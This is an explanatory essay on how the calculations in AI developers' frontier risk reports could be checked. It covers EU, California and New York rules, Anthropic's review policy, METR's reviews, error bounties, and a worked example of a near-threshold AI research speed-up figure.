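The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's severe risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, adds that signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless they can show that it is as safe as one that already complies, or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators have no duty to check the developer's risk calculations.

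Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers that release a new model must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months by default, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the New York and California laws, reports that SB 53 does not require audits. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which probably covers most honest miscalculations.

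New York came closer to requiring a check. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required an annual independent audit of developers' safety protocols, though not of their arithmetic. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, according to a summary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles. The state dropped the audit in March 2026, when it replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. Cooley's comparison doesn't mention a replication rule in the new version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers may redact their published reports if they justify the redactions and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

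Audit requirements could still return. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's expert group had recommended audits, and predicts that safety advocates will keep pushing for them. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to require better documentation of calculations without a new law.

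Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises more outside review than either state requires. It makes this review compulsory if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, so its next heavily redacted report on such models should need a review. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and has 30 days to comment on the report's reasoning, conclusions and redactions.

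A reviewer could recalculate the numbers as part of judging the reasoning, but the policy does not call for this. It also does not require Anthropic to answer each criticism or correct the report. A separate outside review, about once a year, covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the risk reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

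Other companies, the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, made a vaguer pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### Independent review

Anthropic announced in the same update that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such broad access makes it easier to find evidence that contradicts a report. But to check a number, a reviewer needs the individual survey answers, the raw test results and the code that produced the published figure.

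In January 2026, researchers proposed three levels of access for evaluations under the EU code. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information. The scheme increases access to the model and information about it together, but someone looking for a spreadsheet error needs a lot of information and no access to the model. Also in January, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

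METR already grades its criticisms as minor, significant or critical. Developers could also commit to answering every finding publicly, either by correcting the report or by explaining why no correction is necessary. The reviewer would then mark the finding as open or closed. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) promised a further update if the changes Anthropic actually made affected its opinion. A public list of open findings would have let readers see whether the survey count had changed.

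Reviewing a report before publication is harder to arrange. Anthropic's policy allows at most 30 days between the last date a report covers and its publication, and a reviewer gets 30 days to comment. A full review therefore fits only if the company finishes writing on the day the covered period ends. Reviewers could save time by checking the code and the older data in advance. Anthropic also publishes separate analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Its rules on compulsory review don't mention these analyses, although they are the closest to a release decision.

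Reviewers can be under pressure even if nobody has a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information and their most capable internal models. None had the right to approve the published report, but each could redact its own private information, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved what METR would disclose. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested. In some cases it also held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

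Companies' right to withdraw from a review silently causes the same problem as ERROR's need for consent. If the companies with the worst evidence can withdraw unnoticed, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. A developer could fix this by announcing each review when it begins, so that readers could see if it was cancelled.

METR accepts no payment, which protects it from one kind of pressure, but few organisations can afford to work that way. NICE has a better arrangement for regular reviews, because it chooses and pays the reviewers itself. New York will charge large developers a fee to help run its AI office. If a regulator spent part of such a fee on reviewers, developers would fund the reviews but would not choose who did them.

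### Reproducible calculation

The easiest improvement would be a table at the back of each risk report with one row for every number that supports a main conclusion. Each row would give the unrounded number, its formula, its source file and version, and the name of the person who checked it. For Anthropic's February survey, the row would have read "16 employees: 15 answered under 50%, one gave no direct answer", which would have made it hard to write that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

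Some rows would have to be partly blank. METR set a precedent in its November assessment of Anthropic by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table at least lets readers see which conclusions rest on undisclosed numbers.

The developer can publish the data and code when they are harmless. Even organisations that favour openness often don't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or code.

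Where the data are secret, the developer can put them in a sealed package with the code and a list of the expected results. A trusted outsider runs the package on a secure computer and publishes a short certificate listing which numbers were reproduced, much as CODECHECK did for CovidSim. The package should start from the raw test results instead of a typed summary. The outsider should also change some inputs and check whether the results respond sensibly, since a program could print the expected answers without computing them.

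Rerunning the developer's code would repeat any mistakes in it, so the outsider should also recalculate the few most important numbers from the written description, without looking at the code. This is practical for AI risk reports because many of their important numbers are simple counts or ratios. Recounting 16 survey answers, for example, takes minutes, whereas writing an independent version of CovidSim would have taken months.

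### Error bounties

Anthropic already pays outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards, and it could offer a similar bounty for errors in its risk reports. The bounty should cover any number or line of code that contradicts the report's sources or stated method, and any sentence that misdescribes a number. Disputes about assumptions belong in the independent review, because otherwise the bounty's judge would have to settle a scientific disagreement to decide whether to pay someone $500.

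The bounty could use ERROR's scale of minor, moderate and major errors, but any error that moves a number across a threshold should count as major. Someone outside the company should grade the errors, because the company would benefit from calling a major error minor.

An open bounty alone would attract many AI-generated submissions and might leave the dullest pages unread. A developer could also pay two people to check each report independently, even if they find nothing. At 40 hours each and $150 an hour, this would cost $12,000 per report, or $24,000 to $48,000 a year for a company that publishes every three to six months. Comparing the errors each person found would also give a rough estimate of how many both missed.

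Outsiders cannot check redacted numbers. Under Anthropic's policy, however, at least 200 employees will receive the final, unredacted report, and the company could offer them a bounty as well. Employees are not independent, and some would hesitate to embarrass colleagues, but they could still have caught a mistake like the survey count if they also had the survey responses.

### A speed-up just below two

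A made-up example shows which errors each mechanism would catch. Suppose a developer measures its progress with an index that combines many test scores. The index starts at 100 and reaches 108 after 10 months, 120 after 20 and 143.6 after 30. Several models come out in each 10-month period, and AI contributes little to the research until month 20.

Anthropic's policy compares current progress with two baselines, the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose that both are the same here. The index rose 23.6 points in the last ten months, or 2.36 a month, and its fastest earlier rate was 12 points in ten months, or 1.2 a month. The speed-up is

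$$\frac{2.36}{1.2}\approx 1.97,$$

the same figure that METR calculated from one of Anthropic's private indicators. It is just below the threshold of 2. The table shows what the report would contain after each of four mistakes.

| Mistake | Reported speed-up | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the last score as 134.6 instead of 143.6 | 1.22 | Compare the score with the original test result |
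| Code that runs the baseline to month 30 instead of month 20 | 1.33 | Read the code or repeat the calculation separately |
| Rounding 1.97 misleadingly | "Less than 2" | Compare the sentence with the unrounded number |
| Using average progress from month 0 to month 20 as the baseline | 2.36 | Compare the method with the policy |

The source table would catch the typing mistake, because it leads a checker to the original score. A sealed package would catch the mistake only if the package started from the raw results. Bounty hunters would be unlikely to catch it if the latest model was unreleased and its score was secret.

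The coding mistake puts recent progress into the baseline, which makes the acceleration look smaller. Rerunning the code always gives 1.33, but doing the division by hand from the four scores gives 1.97. An open bounty might also work if the code is public, but METR's fitting mistake survived in public code for about a year, so assigning someone to read the code would be safer.

The misleading rounding involves no wrong calculation, so rerunning the calculation would reproduce 1.97 and a careless checker would approve it. A reviewer with the private version would see the problem, and so would any reader if the source table gave the unrounded figure. The best solution is to report the uncertainty too. If the 95% range is roughly 1.5 to 2.7 (a factor of 1.35 either way) and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 46% chance that the true speed-up is above 2.

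The developer announces that it has crossed the threshold because it used the wrong baseline; the correct method puts it just below. The arithmetic is right, so only someone who reads the policy will notice the mistake. If the policy's wording had been only "compared with earlier progress", either baseline would have been defensible, and the choice would have been a disputed assumption instead of an error.

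The source table should list dates as well as scores, because the choice of dates affects the speed-up. Brinsa explains that METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. If the developer in the example used a public release date two months later for its newest model only, the speed-up would fall from 1.97 to 1.64.

The word "double" can cause a mistake. Anthropic's policy defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubled progress makes them 81 times better ($9 \times 9$), not 18 times. A company that used 18 would declare the threshold met at a speed-up of only $\log 18/\log 9$, or about 1.3. Readers of an earlier version of the policy also noticed that "double" could refer to either the models' capabilities or the researchers' productivity, and Anthropic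 clarified in April 2026 that it meant capabilities.

When METR varied its assumptions for the real data, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Every figure in the example falls inside that range, so a reader could not catch any of these mistakes by checking whether the answer seemed plausible.

### Checking in proportion to the stakes

Checking every number in a 186-page report as carefully as those that determine whether the company has crossed a threshold would waste effort. The British government's Aqua Book, a guide to producing reliable analysis, offers a way to divide the work. The Treasury published it in 2015, following a review of the government's models. That review came after officials made errors in awarding the West Coast rail franchise, including in calculating how much financial security bidders had to provide, and ministers cancelled the award in 2012.

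The Aqua Book calls for more checking as an analysis becomes more complex and more depends on it. For a simple, low-stakes calculation, the analyst's own tests and a record of versions may be enough. A complicated model behind a major decision may need outside peer review or an audit. The guide also gives analysis and quality assurance to different people. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether the calculation does what the analyst intended, from validation, which checks whether it suits the question. In the speed-up example, verification would catch the typing and coding mistakes, but the bad baseline is a failure of validation.

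An AI developer could apply this fairly easily. A colleague could compare background figures, such as the number of transcripts searched, with their sources. A second person could recalculate any number that supports a verdict of low risk. If a number determines whether the developer has crossed a threshold, an outsider should recalculate it from raw data before the developer acts on it. The closer the number is to the threshold, the more carefully it should be checked, since an error of 2% could change the verdict at 1.97 but not at 1.2. A first answer of 1.2 still needs checking, though, because the typing mistake in the example turned 1.97 into 1.22.

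### Secrets, delay and the supply of reviewers

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, because some details would help competitors and others, such as those of a biological weapons test, could help an attacker. A trusted outsider can still check the calculations under a confidentiality agreement. The outsider can confirm that a model passed 12 of 40 tests, for example, without publishing the tests. Anthropic's policy also lets it send different sections to reviewers with different expertise, so the biological data need not go to every reviewer.

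When a report is checked confidentially, the public still has to rely on the checker. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Such redactions may justify giving a government body access too. Mowshowitz goes further, endorsing a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Delay is a serious problem when models improve within months, but recalculating a few ratios takes much less time than assessing a whole argument. A developer could publish after checking the calculations and add the full review later, provided it does not present the first check as an endorsement of the conclusions.

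There are also few qualified reviewers. METR's November assessment took roughly half a person-year of work. If four companies each needed three such assessments a year, the work would occupy more than six people full-time, all of whom would have to understand AI research and have no financial stake in the companies. Checking calculations requires less specialised skill, so statisticians and accountants could do much of it, and AI systems are already good at finding wrong numbers. That would leave people like METR's staff more time to review the arguments.

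### Whether the numbers are worth checking

Some critics may worry that checking sums will distract from weak reasoning. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, in its August report, in effect concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. Recalculating the figures would not reveal that problem. METR's main criticism of the February survey was also about inference.

A "numbers verified" certificate could make such a report look sounder than it is, so the certificate should list what the checker did not assess. But the checks can also expose weak reasoning. A source table with "lowest available answer: under 50%" beside the verdict "very low" would have made the gap between the two obvious to anyone who read the row.

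Cotra argues more broadly that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing safety claims. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has agreed on how to measure the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. Shared standards could come later.

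This is a good reason not to demand a precise probability of catastrophe now, but a weaker reason to skip checking the survey counts, test scores and speed-ups that companies already publish and use in their decisions. Publishing more evidence would make those figures easier to check, so the two proposals mostly support each other.

Other researchers want more numbers. In late 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and AI models playing the role of experts, estimate what a given benchmark score would mean for each factor, and a simulation combines their estimates.

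Models like these show which guesses a conclusion depends on, but small errors accumulate in them. If the four factors are multiplied together and each is 30% too high, the estimated damage is almost three times the true value ($1.3^4 \approx 2.86$). A checker can confirm that the program multiplied the factors correctly and copied the experts' answers accurately, but checking whether the experts were right requires evidence from real attacks. Developers that sign the EU code have already agreed to estimate the likelihood and severity of each severe risk, so both checks will matter for them even if Cotra is right that the science isn't ready.
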